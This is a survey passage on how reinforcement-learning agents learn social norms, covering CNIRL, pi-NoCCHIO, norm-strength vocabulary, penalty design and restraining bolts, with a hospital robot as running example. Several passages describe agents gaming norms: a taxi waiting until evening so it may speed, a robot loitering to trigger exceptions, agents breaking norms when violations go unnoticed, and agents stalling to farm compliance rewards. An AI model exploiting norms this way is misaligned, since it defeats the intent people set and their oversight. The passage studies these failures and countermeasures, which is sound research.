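Suppose the hospital robot has a norm of keeping quiet, which gives −1 for speaking, and a norm of answering questions, which gives +1 for speaking and −1 for silence. The task reward is the same either way, so we can leave it out of the comparison. When nobody has asked a question, the scores might be 0.7 for quiet, 0.1 for answering and 0.2 for the task. Speaking is then worth −0.7 + 0.1 = −0.6 and silence −0.1, so the robot says nothing. When the patient asks a question, the scores for quiet and answering swap. Speaking is now worth −0.1 + 0.7 = 0.6 and silence −0.7, so the robot answers. The robot keeps both norms, which looked contradictory as fixed rules, and changes only how much each one counts.

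CNIRL learns the scores by comparing what the demonstrator did with what the current model would have done. If the demonstrator's action earns more reward under one norm than the model's average choice does, the network raises that norm's score for similar situations. CNIRL adjusts the rewards at the same time, which makes the scores somewhat hard to interpret, because a low score on a large reward can lead to the same behaviour as a high score on a small one. A score of 0.1 could therefore mean either that the norm barely applies or that it is weak.

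The main attraction of the method is the saving in computation. One planning sweep updates the value of every state once, and for each action it considers moves from every state to every other. Take 100 states, ten norms and ten yes-or-no features of the context, which make 1,024 contexts. The cost per action is

- with the context folded into the state: (100 × 1,024)² ≈ 10,500,000,000 steps
- with one reward function per norm: 10 × 100² = 100,000 steps

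The second figure is about 100,000 times smaller. Adding another yes-or-no feature would quadruple the first figure but leave the second unchanged, unless the feature came with a new norm.

CNIRL achieves this by observing the context at each step and planning as if it will stay the same. If visiting hours start in five minutes, a robot using CNIRL may begin vacuuming a patient's room because nobody is visiting now, whereas a robot that included the context in its planning state could predict that it wouldn't finish in time. CNIRL is therefore best suited to tasks so short or so easy to interrupt that a change of context does little harm.

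### The cocktail party and the marathon

Guo and colleagues tested CNIRL in two simulations, each with 500 demonstrations by a programmed expert. The first builds on the milk-fetching task of Wu and Lin, who had argued that inverse reinforcement learning would struggle with such tasks because they involve so many possible contexts to demonstrate. In it, a waiter crosses a 15-by-15 grid to reach the kitchen. Guests start wanting drinks or snacks at random times, and the waiter should go to the nearest guest who wants something and keep away from the rest.

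In the second simulation, a supply car follows a marathon runner who is faster than it is. If the runner is tired, they rest at a supply point for four time steps, and the car has to get there before they leave. If the runner isn't tired, the car should stay away from the supply point. This is harder than the party simulation because the car has to commit early and the runner won't wait.

Guo and colleagues compared CNIRL with three standard kinds of inverse reinforcement learning, known as Bayesian, maximum entropy and maximum likelihood. With only one guest or one supply point, all four learned to help every time help was needed. They differed in how well they learned to keep away:

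- At the party, all four reduced the rate at which they disturbed a guest who wanted nothing, though the maximum entropy method did worse than the others.
- In the marathon, CNIRL never disturbed a runner who didn't need a break. The maximum entropy and maximum likelihood methods did so sometimes, and training did not reduce the rate.

As Guo and colleagues added guests or supply points, the run time of CNIRL grew in proportion, while that of the other three methods grew exponentially. The Bayesian method was still faster than CNIRL in the range they tested because it uses a faster planning method. They expect CNIRL to become the faster of the two with more guests, which is a reasonable extrapolation from the two curves.

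The other two methods were too slow to run with five guests or five supply points, so Guo and colleagues compared only CNIRL and the Bayesian method. Both managed the party. In the marathon, CNIRL learned to help and seldom disturbed the runner. The Bayesian method was worse at helping, and its car never caught up with the runner, so its record of not disturbing the runner means little.

These results support the claim that an agent can learn when to apply which norm, at least when the conditions are few and easy to observe. As in the Pac-Man experiment, the designers supplied the relevant features, in this case whether each guest wanted something. They also fixed the number of reward functions. A robot watching nurses would have to work out for itself that it matters whether a curtain is closed, but not what colour it is.

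### Separating a norm from its exceptions

Alcaraz objects that methods of this kind make it hard for people to change when a norm applies. CNIRL is less open to this criticism than most, because it keeps each norm's reward separate from its activation score. But the scores come from a neural network, so a head nurse who wanted the quiet rule to stop applying during ward rounds couldn't simply write that exception in as a rule.

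In Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, each norm has an explicit condition that activates it. For example, "Do not stop on the road" applies only to a vehicle that is on the road. The system handles exceptions separately, using arguments for and against them. These arguments come from models of the stakeholders, which in Alcaraz's example are a taxi company and the police.

Suppose an autonomous taxi has stopped on the road beside an almost empty car park. The company's model contains the argument that taxis may stop to pick up passengers, which would defeat the norm. The police model contains the argument that this exception doesn't apply when there is parking nearby. To decide, the program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeats this until nothing changes. Nothing attacks the argument about parking, so the program accepts it and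 rejects the exception for taxis. The norm therefore still applies, and the taxi has broken it.

In a hospital, a patient's question could defeat the quiet rule in the same way, and a sleeping patient in the next bed could defeat that exception. Alcaraz found that a program could do this kind of reasoning quickly, evaluating a network of 2,000 arguments in about 6 milliseconds.

During training, the taxi receives the result of this reasoning as a violation signal, separate from its reward for carrying passengers. It learns one set of Q-values for violations and another for reward. To choose an action, it finds the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the one with the highest expected reward among them.

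Alcaraz tested the system on a ten-by-ten grid with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million learning steps, which took about ten minutes, the taxi broke no norms and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. It lost the other two because one norm depended on whether it was still morning, and the taxi could tell the time only roughly, so it didn't know exactly when the morning would end.

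In another version, an operator could switch off the exceptions to the speed limit. During training, the exceptions were switched off at random 10% of the time, and the taxi learned to keep to the limit whenever they were off. However, Alcaraz compared only two variants of the same agent, so the tests show that the parts work together but not whether the arguments work better than an ordinary list of exceptions.

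The taxi also gets none of the efficiency that CNIRL offers. During training, π-NoCCHIO uses the arguments to signal whether the taxi broke a norm, but afterwards the taxi chooses actions by its Q-values alone. Its state therefore has to include anything that affects the norms, such as the time of day. π-NoCCHIO makes the conditions easier for people to understand, but it does little to help the taxi learn them.

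### When the robot misreads the situation

All three systems assume that the robot perceives its situation correctly. Malle and colleagues expect three kinds of mistakes from a norm-learning robot: misidentifying the context, knowing too few of the norms for a context, and misjudging how strong a norm is. Misidentifying the context is probably the worst of these, because it can replace the whole set of norms at once. A robot that mistakes a patient's room for the nurses' break room could apply all of the break room's norms there, not only those about noise.

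How a robot handles uncertainty about its context affects what it does. Suppose it is 80% sure that a room is empty, and vacuuming is worth 1 if the room is empty and −10 if a patient is asleep behind the curtain. A robot that acts on the most likely context will start vacuuming. One that weighs both possibilities will calculate that vacuuming has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, and will look behind the curtain first.

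Krishnamoorthy's decision tree handles a related problem, in which the robot can't observe some feature at all. Every question in the tree comes with a provisional answer about which norms are active, based on what the robot has established so far. If the robot sees a fire in the hallway but can't tell whether anyone is there, it stops at that question and puts out the fire. This works well if the missing feature would only have refined the answer, but badly if the feature would have reversed it, for example if the robot should have got someone out first.

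The robot may also be unsure of the norm itself. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, represent this uncertainty with Dempster–Shafer theory, which uses a range instead of a single probability. If half of a hundred nurses say that robots should knock before entering the linen room, the range is narrow and centred on 0.5. If no nurse has given an opinion, the range runs from 0 to 1. A robot that stored only a single number might record 0.5 in both cases, even though asking another nurse would be far more useful in the second.

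Correcting a robot that has mistaken its context doesn't always fix the mistake, and can make things worse. If the robot wrongly believes it is in the break room and a nurse tells it to be quiet, it may conclude that people must be quiet in break rooms, adding a false norm to its mistake about where it is. Malle and colleagues avoid this at first by having the human teacher tell the robot which context it is in. In later versions of their training game, the robot has to recognise the context itself and work out whether a correction concerns the context, a missing norm or a norm's strength. People would have to be quite explicit for this to work, as in Malle and colleagues' example, "No, we aren't in the patient room".

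### Situations that nobody has described

When the robot encounters a new context, Krishnamoorthy's tree substitutes the most similar known element. For example, the robot may have norms for a house's owner cooking in the kitchen but never have encountered a guest cooking there. Two kinds of people count as similar if they appear in similar places doing similar tasks. The closest match to a guest is the owner, so the robot applies the norms for the owner to the guest.

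This seems fine for cooking, but less so if the guest were going through the desk in the study. Owners and guests use the same rooms and do many of the same things there, but the similarity measure doesn't account for their different rights. In a hospital, visitors and nurses both spend a lot of time talking to patients at the bedside, so a robot that had never seen a visitor at the medicine cabinet might treat one there as a nurse. Krishnamoorthy measured how much memory and search time the tree needs, but not how often its substitutions lead to the right norms.

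CNIRL has a different weakness in that its activation scores don't show when a situation is unfamiliar. The scores add up to 1 in every situation, so the network produces them for a fire drill just as it does for an ordinary morning, even if the robot has never seen a fire drill and should ask. This problem couldn't arise in either of Guo and colleagues' simulations, because the test situations were made up of the same elements as the demonstrations.

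With π-NoCCHIO, a norm stays in force if nobody has thought of an exception, so the robot errs on the side of obeying it. But if nobody has thought of a condition that should activate the norm, it stays inactive in that situation. A rule to be quiet "in a patient's room" wouldn't apply when the hospital puts beds in the corridor during a flu epidemic, and the robot would be as noisy there as in any other corridor. Writing norms broadly and adding exceptions is therefore safer than writing them narrowly, though the robot will sometimes obey a norm that everyone else has sensibly dropped.

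### Agents that change the situation

Guo and colleagues assume that the agent's actions can't affect the context. This is rarely true outside a simulation. For example, serving a guest a drink changes the context, because the guest no longer wants one. An agent that can change which norms apply may also learn to deactivate the inconvenient ones.

Alcaraz discovered by accident that an agent can learn to wait for a situation in which a norm doesn't apply. In one version of the taxi simulation, waiting without a passenger carried no penalty. The rules also treated any taxi with a passenger in the evening as running late, which allowed it to speed. The taxi learned to wait until evening before it picked anyone up. It broke no norms and earned the highest possible reward, 140.5 points.

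Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. People do it too. Alcaraz suggests that some people adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners were allowed out for walks. Norm avoidance is also possible in a version of Pac-Man by Neufeld and others, where the agent mustn't eat ghosts, except in self-defence when it is next to an orange one. The agent can therefore earn extra points by seeking out orange ghosts.

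The hospital robot could do the same with the quiet rule, which stops applying when a patient asks a question. If it earned a reward for every completed satisfaction survey, it might learn to stand silently at the bedside until the patient asked what it wanted, because it could then speak and request a survey.

To prevent this, Alcaraz has the agent keep track of its own part in creating exceptions. The agent counts as responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than some other available action would have. It then tries to avoid going against a norm whose exception it brought about, even though this isn't strictly a violation. There are two excuses. One is that something else caused the exception and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal. The other is that the exception was an unavoidable side effect of pursuing another legitimate goal.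 (Alcaraz's formal definition literally requires both excuses at once, but the explanation and the tests treat either as sufficient.)

Alcaraz tested three versions of this approach on six small cases. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule, which gives the agent a reason to wait at a stop, collect extra passengers and then speed to the next one. An agent that only maximised its reward behaved correctly in one of the six cases, while the three versions did so in four, five and six. Since Alcaraz wrote both the definition and the cases, the perfect score mainly confirms that the last version implements the definition.

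The definition can have odd consequences. Suppose the robot may hurry through the corridors only when a delivery is late, and it stops on the way to help a patient who has fallen. It could have kept going, so it is responsible for being late. Whether it may now hurry depends on whether its designers listed helping patients among its goals. Alcaraz also points out that the method doesn't cover agents that work together. Two robots could each create the exceptions the other needs.

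CNIRL and the modular process plan as if the norms now in force will stay in force. This has the advantage that neither can plan to get a norm lifted, as the taxi could because it had learned how its situation would change over time. But it also rules out legitimate ways of changing the context, such as when a nurse knocks on a patient's door and waits to hear "come in". A robot that couldn't foresee that knocking might lift the ban on entering would have no reason to knock, unless a separate norm required it to.

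Alcaraz's method doesn't reliably distinguish asking for permission from cheating either, because it only covers norms defeated by an exception. If the designers write "do not enter" with an exception for rooms where the patient has agreed, a robot that knocks and gets the patient's agreement has brought about the exception, so going in may count as norm avoidance. If they write "do not enter without the patient's agreement", the norm stops applying once the patient agrees, so going in doesn't count as avoidance. But with this kind of wording, the method would also miss a robot that has to be quiet "while the patient is asleep" and wakes the patient by bumping into the bed.

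## Expressing the strength of a norm as a penalty

The hospital robot needs to know how much each norm matters, as well as which norms apply. It should treat a norm against chatting while it works very differently from one against giving a patient someone else's medication, though it may be subject to both. Malle and colleagues express each norm's strength as a force between −1 and +1. This number is useful only if people roughly agree on how strong norms are and designers turn that strength into something that changes what the robot does.

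### Words for strong and weak norms

Most deontic logics have a single operator for all prohibitions and another for all prescriptions, but English has dozens of words for them. *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (Malle, 2020) tested whether people treat these words as degrees of strength or as rough synonyms. If the words were synonyms, people would have no reason to rank them in the same order.

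He ran four online studies, in which each participant judged either prohibitions or prescriptions:

- In Study 1, 94 people whose answers were usable ranked 23 terms from strongest to weakest.
- In Study 2, 393 people rated about half as many terms each, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average ratings correlated with the average ranks at 0.98. Terms that appeared in two different lists got almost the same rating in both, so the surrounding words made little difference.
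- In Study 3, 202 people imagined joining a new community and learning its norms. They rated how strongly the community wanted or opposed a behaviour described as, say, "required" or "forbidden".
- In Study 4, 201 people both ranked and rated eight terms. Malle kept the ones that were clearly separate by both measures.

The result is a scale with five levels on each side. The ratings run from 1 ("a little bit") to 11 ("extremely").

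| Prohibition | Mean rating | Prescription | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frowned upon | 4.25 | Suggested | 5.36 |
| Objectionable | 5.89 | Encouraged | 6.31 |
| Unacceptable | 7.31 | Called for | 7.31 |
| Barred | 9.47 | Expected | 8.87 |
| Forbidden | 10.58 | Required | 10.30 |

(The confidence interval given for "frowned upon", 3.94 to 5.08, isn't centred on 4.25, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.) Words for permission fall in between, and some lean towards discouragement or encouragement. On a separate scale from −1 (slightly discouraged) to +1 (slightly encouraged), "tolerated" averaged −0.25 and "permitted" 0.41.

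Malle measured agreement by correlating each person's answers with those of the group. The average correlation in Study 1 was 0.60 for prescriptions and 0.76 for prohibitions, and the correlations in Study 4 were between 0.74 and 0.83. In earlier data on how people judge various actions, the figures were 0.68 for good actions and 0.72 for bad ones. People therefore agree on the strength of these words about as much as they do on good and bad behaviour. A few participants in each study tended to answer in the opposite direction from everyone else, perhaps because they had read the scale backwards. Malle left them out of the averages, which made little difference in Study 1.

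The participants judged the words without any particular action in mind. Malle doesn't know whether an "unacceptable" harm is always worse than an "objectionable" one, or whether the steps between neighbouring words are equally large. If designers used the ratings as penalties, three frowned-upon actions would add up to 12.75, more than the 10.58 for one forbidden action. But the instructions for Study 1 gave killing someone out of hatred as an example of a very strongly prohibited action, and hardly anyone would think three breaches of etiquette are worse than that. The scale is good evidence of how people rank norms, but not of how many weak norms are worth one strong one.

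### Where a norm enters a decision

Morris and Cushman (2018), in *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, ask which variable in a reinforcement learner's decision a norm would have to change for people to comply. When the hospital robot arrives with medication, the norm about announcing itself could enter its decision in at least three places:

- *The value of an outcome.* The robot gets a penalty if it startles the patient. It will look for any way to avoid this, such as a chime.
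- *The value of an action.* The robot gets a penalty for going in silently, even if the patient is asleep and never notices.
- *The available options.* Going in silently isn't among the robot's choices, so no reward could persuade it to do so.

Cushman (2013) describes a similar distinction between actions and outcomes in research on how people and machines learn. One type of algorithm assigns value to an action based on the rewards or punishments that followed it before, without representing what made it good or bad. The other predicts what an action will cause and assigns value to the result.

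If people follow norms mainly because certain actions have acquired a value for them, they should still comply when they have no time to think about consequences. People often cooperate more in economic games when they have to decide quickly, which seems to support this. Morris and Cushman point out that time pressure might just make people kinder. However, it also makes them quicker to retaliate, which fits better with following a norm of reciprocity than with kindness. In one study, people cooperated more under time pressure even after researchers had tried to teach them a norm of competition. But those people contributed only about one cent less, out of forty, than people who had been taught to cooperate, so they had probably not adopted the new norm. A better experiment would vary both the time pressure and the presence of the norm, but in many cases nobody has run one.

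A robot's designer can express the strength of a norm by attaching a larger or smaller penalty to an outcome or an action. Removing an option allows no such degrees, because the option is either available or not. For example, removing the robot's option to enter silently would make a mild norm of politeness as binding as the ban on mixing up medication.

Malle and colleagues see a further advantage in attaching value to actions. A robot that does so can follow a norm even when it can't predict the outcome, because it relies on the community's judgment that compliance will turn out acceptably. A robot that instead rules out forbidden states may get stuck or make many mistakes if it can't predict which state an action will lead to.

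### A penalty works like a price

The simplest way to enforce a norm is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when it breaks the norm. Suppose a norm forbids Pac-Man from eating ghosts, but eating one earns the agent 200 points and complying earns nothing. With a penalty of 150, the agent still gains 50 points by eating the ghost, so it breaks the norm. With a penalty of 250, it would lose 50 points, so it complies.

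The weaker penalty would still prevent any violation worth less than 150 points. A penalty of 2,500 would have the same effect here as one of 250. Norms with these two penalties differ in force, but nobody could tell this from the agent's behaviour until it could gain more than 250 points by breaking one of them.

The number 250 has no meaning on its own, however. The same penalty can be ample or far too small, depending on the rest of the problem:

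| Situation | Value of breaking the norm | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 200 − 250 = −50 | Complies |
| The designer multiplies all task rewards by ten | 2,000 − 250 = 1,750 | Breaks the norm |
| The penalty comes five steps later, γ = 0.9 | 200 − 148 = 52 | Breaks the norm |
| The penalty comes five steps later, γ = 0.99 | 200 − 238 = −38 | Complies |
| The action leads to a penalty only half the time | 200 − 125 = 75 | Breaks the norm |

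Whether the last result is sensible depends on why the penalty is uncertain. If the action turns out to be harmless half the time, it makes sense for the robot to avoid it less strongly. But if a nurse fails to notice half of the violations, the robot will treat a strong norm as a weak one, and it may learn to break the norm when nobody is looking.

The penalty needed also depends on the agent's best legal alternative. In an invented example from Alcaraz, a taxi expects a return of 100 if it stops and 80 if it drives at 70 kilometres an hour, but both break a norm. It can legally drive at 50 for a return of 60, or at 30 for a return of 40. A penalty just above 40 per violation is enough to make it comply. If heavy traffic limited it to 30 kilometres an hour, the penalty would have to exceed 60.

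Alcaraz's own taxi avoids this problem because it compares rewards only among the actions with the fewest violations. It drives at 50 no matter how much reward it could get by stopping or speeding. But this also means that the smallest violation outweighs any amount of reward, so a norm against something frowned upon overrides the task as completely as a norm against something forbidden.

Penalties depend so much on the surrounding rewards that comparing them across projects is a poor way to judge how strongly designers feel about a norm. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, report that collision penalties in published reward functions for self-driving cars range from 10 to 1,000. The designers may have agreed about how bad collisions are but used different units.

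A very large penalty can stop the agent from doing its job. In an experiment with *NormGym*, agents earned 10 points for each advance towards the goal and lost 0.1 per step. Without penalties for breaking the norm or for collisions, a simple neural network completed the task in 100% of tests on a familiar layout, but did so while following the norm in only 6.7%. With penalties of 20 for breaking the norm and 5 for collisions, it completed the task in 10.7% of tests, and did so while following the norm in 8.0%. A different type of network completed the task in 98.3% of tests without the penalties and 16.0% with them, while the share of tests in which it both completed the task and followed the norm rose from 8.7% to 12.7%.

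One possible reason is that the agents spent much of their time waiting. This is plausible because an agent could wait for 200 steps before losing as much as it would from one violation. The size of the penalty doesn't fully explain the waiting, because the agents also had to work out what the norm was, and an agent that can't tell which actions break a norm has good reason to do nothing. The experiment also added both penalties at once, so it doesn't show how much of the drop was due to the norm.

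### Efficiency as one more norm

Malle and colleagues propose treating efficiency as a norm with its own force, instead of the usual approach of measuring norms in units of reward. This would avoid the need for an exchange rate between norms and task rewards. For example, "Be efficient" might be a mild prescription with a force of 0.3. The robot would then try to satisfy as many norms as possible and minimize the total force of the norms it breaks.

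Their reason is that the two kinds of value behave differently. Designers can measure the time or energy a robot saves in units that stay the same over time. The value of complying with a norm is often symbolic, and it can change as the community's views change. People can still say how important the robot's speed is compared with its politeness, even if they don't know how many points politeness should be worth.

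Suppose the norm that the robot should announce itself has a force of 0.6 and the efficiency norm has a force of 0.3. If the robot can follow only one, it should announce itself. But announcing itself takes five seconds, whereas waiting for a talkative patient to finish might take three minutes, and the longer delay should count for more. If the efficiency norm instead has a force of 0.3 per minute lost, the five seconds count for 0.025 and the three minutes for 0.9. The robot would then still announce itself, but it would interrupt the patient if the norm against interrupting also had a force of 0.6.

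Someone therefore still has to decide how many minutes are worth how much force, but the proposal gives that decision to members of the community instead of a programmer, and it puts the question in terms they can answer. The graded vocabulary could help, since a teacher in the norm-learning game could correct the robot by telling it that speed is "encouraged" but announcing itself is "expected".

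Malle and colleagues also suggest a threshold, such as a force of 0.5, below which the robot must consult a supervisor before it trades one norm against another. Requiring consultation above the threshold seems more useful, because a robot should ask before it breaks a strong norm, and asking before it breaks a weak one would constantly bother people about trivial matters.

### Why compliance should earn nothing

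Rewarding an agent for following norms can discourage it from finishing its task, because it follows most norms most of the time without doing anything. Suppose it gets 50 points for finishing a task that takes 10 steps, plus 1 point for every step on which it breaks no norm. It earns 60 points if it finishes promptly, but 100 if it lingers for 100 steps and never finishes. With a penalty for violations and no reward for compliance, lingering would earn nothing and the agent would finish the task.

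Malle and colleagues make the same point about prohibitions, which are endless. At any moment a robot is refraining from crashing into countless objects, and it shouldn't be rewarded for each one.

Conditional norms have this problem because an "if" statement is logically true whenever its condition is false. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) gives the example of a rule that cars must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. A car satisfies this rule whenever there are no pedestrians, so a self-driving car rewarded for satisfying it could collect a large reward on an empty road by never reaching its destination.

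Could a designer get around this by choosing the reward carefully? Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, prove that in some environments no reward works. In their example, a merchant gets 50 points for collecting a piece of ore or wood and another 100 for delivering it to market. A norm forbids taking wood, and the merchant receives a reward r on every step on which it doesn't break this norm. It starts in a dangerous area, where it can fight its way out or go on trying in vain to escape. After 15 failed attempts it loses 50 points and the run ends. Two conditions have to hold:

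- *The merchant must prefer compliance to taking the wood.* The wood is worth 50 at once and 100 at the market six steps later, so r must be greater than 50 + 100γ⁶. With γ = 0.9, this is 103.1.
- *The merchant must prefer finishing to lingering.* Lingering lasts five steps longer and earns r on each of them, so these extra rewards must be worth less than the ore and the avoided loss of 50. With γ = 0.9, r must be less than 60.0.

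No reward can be both above 103.1 and below 60.0, but a different discount factor can solve the problem. With γ = 0.5, any reward between about 52 and 6,600 would satisfy both conditions. But the merchant would then value a sale ten steps away at about a thousandth of its price, which would make it very bad at planning. Neufeld and colleagues add that designers may already have tuned the discount factor for the task.

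Replacing the reward with a penalty removes the conflict. The penalty for taking wood still has to be above 103.1, but it has no upper limit, because lingering no longer earns the merchant anything.

A designer might instead reward compliance only when the norm applies. The nurse in the Q-learning example did this when she gave the robot +1 for announcing itself. A robot trained this way has a reason to make the norm apply more often. If it went in and out of Ms. Jones's room ten times and announced itself each time, it would collect ten points, as much as the medication was worth.

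### Tracking violations with an automaton

To penalise a violation, the program has to recognise one, which is harder when the norm refers to earlier events. Neufeld and colleagues adapted a technique by De Giacomo and others called the restraining bolt, after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The original gives the agent an extra reward whenever it satisfies a formula in temporal logic. The normative version subtracts a penalty instead, and works in four steps:

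1. The designer writes a violation specification, a formula that becomes true exactly when the agent has broken the norm. If there is already a formula for compliance, its negation will do.
2. A program converts the formula into an automaton, which consists of a few states and a table of rules for moving between them. The automaton reads the facts and the agent's action at every step.
3. When the automaton reaches a state that marks a violation, the program subtracts the penalty from the agent's reward.
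4. The automaton resets, so that it can register the next violation.

Take the norm that if a patient has asked the hospital robot a question, it must answer before it leaves the room. The violation specification, with F for "eventually" and U for "until", is

F(question ∧ (¬answer U leave))

The robot violates the norm if the patient asks a question and the robot leaves without answering. The automaton needs three states: "no open question", "open question" and "violation". Suppose handing over medication earns a reward of 10, answering takes a step that reduces the reward by 1, and the penalty for a violation is 8.

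| Step | Event | State of the automaton | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot enters | No open question | 0 |
| 2 | The patient asks a question | Open question | 0 |
| 3 | The robot hands over the medication | Open question | +10 |
| 4 | The robot leaves without answering | Violation, then back to no open question | −8 |

Without discounting, this robot earns 2. If it had answered before leaving, it would have earned 9. If the patient had asked nothing, the automaton would have stayed in its starting state and the robot would have earned 10, with no bonus for having followed a norm that never applied.

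The automaton's state becomes part of the robot's state. Otherwise, the robot would be in the same state at step 4 whether or not it had left a question unanswered, and it couldn't learn to behave differently in the two cases.

With this memory, each norm of this kind doubles the number of states. Norms that concern only the present step, such as not vacuuming while a patient is asleep, add no states, because their automaton always returns to its starting state. The method still needs less computation at each step than some alternatives, because it only looks up a rule in a table, while they run a theorem prover whenever the agent reaches a new state in training.

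Neufeld and colleagues tested the bolt on a larger map, where the merchant trained for 5,000 episodes under each set of norms. Three of the results show what the design can handle:

- *Repeated violations.* The merchant had to cross one dangerous area, which broke a norm, but it could avoid another. It avoided the other one. Without the reset it would have gone through both, because it would have been subject to the penalty either way after the first violation.
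- *Exceptions.* Taking wood carried a penalty of 100, but a permission allowed the merchant to take some if it had none. The program implemented this as a reward of 100 that exactly cancelled the penalty. The merchant took wood once.
- *Deadlines.* A norm required the merchant to reach the market by sunset, with a penalty of 50. The merchant chose a shorter and less profitable route and arrived in time.

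These demonstrations use one small map and don't compare the bolt with other methods. They show that the bolt can express such norms, but not how reliably it would work in a setting as complicated as a hospital.

### Where the numbers come from

The merchant's penalty was 5 for entering a dangerous area, 50 for missing the deadline and 100 for taking wood. Neufeld and colleagues found these values by trial and error, looking for ones that made the merchant comply. Such a penalty mainly reflects what the merchant would gain from the violation, so these values don't mean that the ban on taking wood was twenty times as strong as the ban on entering dangerous areas. If the price of wood doubled, a penalty of 100 might no longer be enough, even though the norm hadn't changed.

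A penalty can therefore be used either to make the agent comply whenever it can or to express how strong the norm is. For compliance, the penalty only has to be large enough, and a program can calculate it. AIhub describes a later version of the bolt that does this, including for several ranked norms at once. To express strength, the penalty also has to be small enough that the agent breaks the norm when people would want it to. Designers would have to find that limit by asking people what would justify a violation, for example whether the robot may enter unannounced to save a minute, or only to save a life.

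Programmers often choose the numbers by intuition and adjust them until the agent behaves as intended. Rigley and colleagues cite an experiment in which experts needed an average of four attempts to design a good reward function for a grid of only sixteen squares. They propose taking the numbers from mathematical models that specialists already use to make decisions. They compared the two approaches in three simulated drone tasks, each on five grids of 20 by 20 squares. For every grid, one programmer wrote five successive reward functions by hand, and a model supplied the numbers for a sixth.

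In the disaster task, the drone chose a route for dropping emergency aid. The model predicted deaths, people affected and financial damage from each area's population, size and economic output. Rigley and colleagues multiplied the three predictions together and shifted the result below zero so that the drone wouldn't circle over valuable squares to collect more reward. The hand-set versions gave 10 to 100 points for each of five hotspots. The modelled reward led to routes that covered more predicted damage than the average for the hand-set versions on four of the five grids, but the best hand-set version sometimes did better.

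In the wildlife task, the drone had to cross a game reserve without scaring animals away. A standard set of equations modelled how predator and prey populations affect each other, and the drone lost more reward the more it disturbed those populations. It caused no disturbance on any grid with this reward, but often disturbed the animals when the penalty for scaring them was set by hand at 10 or 50.

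In the medical task, the drone carried a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest. The model gives the chance of survival after t minutes as

0.549 × t^(−0.584)

The chance of survival is 55% after one minute, 37% after two and 14% after ten. The second minute of delay lowers it by 18 percentage points, and the tenth by only about one. A hand-set penalty of 1 per square is the same however long the patient has already waited, yet it did as well as the model. Both rewards favour the shortest route, so the model's extra precision didn't change the best route. It would matter if the drone had to choose between a patient one minute away and another ten minutes away.

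The comparison gives the modelled rewards some advantages. Rigley and colleagues measured success largely by the quantities their models predict, so the drones with modelled rewards had trained on something very close to the test. They also compared these drones with the average of all five hand-set attempts, whereas a designer would use only the best one. The wildlife result is the most convincing, because the drones with hand-set penalties often failed even to avoid the animals, which was what those penalties were meant to achieve.

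Using a model doesn't remove the programmer's judgement either. Rigley and colleagues still had to choose the reward for reaching the destination, which they set at 50. They multiplied deaths, people affected and financial damage because they considered them equally important, but an area with twice as much of each then counts eight times as much. Adding the three after putting them on a common scale would also have treated them as equally important, and might have sent the drone elsewhere.

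Models of this kind estimate how much harm an action does. This is useful for norms that exist to prevent a measurable harm, such as the norm against delaying a defibrillator. It is much less useful for a norm such as announcing oneself, whose force depends on how strongly patients and staff demand it. Survival curves don't contain that information, so designers would have to get it from the patients and staff.

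## Conflicting norms and duties that follow a violation

A hospital robot can't always follow every norm that applies to it. If the only quick way to a patient in pain leads through the families' waiting room, the robot must either cut through the room or keep the patient waiting. Once it has broken a norm, it also needs to know what to do next, such as apologising to the families.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), studied these problems in Pac-Man. They trained agents under different combinations of four rules:

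- *A ban.* Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.
- *An exception*, which permits something that another norm forbids. Pac-Man may eat blue ghosts, so the ban now covers only orange ones.
- *A conflicting duty.* Two norms conflict when an agent can't follow both. Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, so if it is also under the ban and plays on past 100 points, it has to break one of the two.
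- *A contrary-to-duty obligation*, which arises because the agent has violated another duty. After eating a ghost, Pac-Man must stop for one turn.

Any system that treats norms as limits the agent never crosses has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, because it contains no instructions for an agent that has crossed one. A restraining bolt avoids this problem by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward for each violation. Suppose the penalty is 300 for eating a ghost and 50 for failing to stop afterwards. The agent loses nothing if it leaves the ghosts alone, 300 if it eats one and stops, and 350 if it eats one and plays on. The penalties therefore give it a reason to stop after eating a ghost without giving it a reason to eat one.

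### Calculating penalties from a ranking

When norms conflict, the sizes of the penalties determine which one the agent breaks. With the original restraining bolt for norms, designers had to find these sizes by trial and error. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) introduce an ordered normative restraining bolt, which calculates the sizes from the designers' ranking of the norms by importance.

The ranking is lexicographic, which means that no gain on a lower norm can make up for any loss on a higher one. The agent first looks for the policies with the fewest expected violations of the top norm. Among those, it looks for the ones with the fewest violations of the next norm, and so on down the list. Its task comes last. To make these comparisons possible, each norm has its own value function, which estimates how many violations of that norm lie ahead. (This also lets designers switch a norm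 off after training.)

The calculation has three steps:

1. A method called convex hull value iteration finds every policy that would be the best one under some set of penalties.
2. The program sorts these policies by the ranking and picks the top one.
3. Linear programming, a standard technique for finding the smallest or largest value that satisfies a list of inequalities, finds the smallest penalties under which the chosen policy earns more than any other.

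The agent then learns by ordinary Q-learning with these penalties. Suppose the hospital robot has to deliver medication and come back. Its top norm is to deliver on time, and its second is not to cut through the waiting room. It has four possible routes. The last column subtracts 4 for being late and 5 for each cut through the waiting room.

| Route | Late deliveries | Cuts through the waiting room | Task reward | Reward after penalties |
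|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting room there, corridor back | 0 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Waiting room both ways | 0 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| Corridor both ways | 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Corridor there, waiting room back | 1 | 1 | 12 | 3 |

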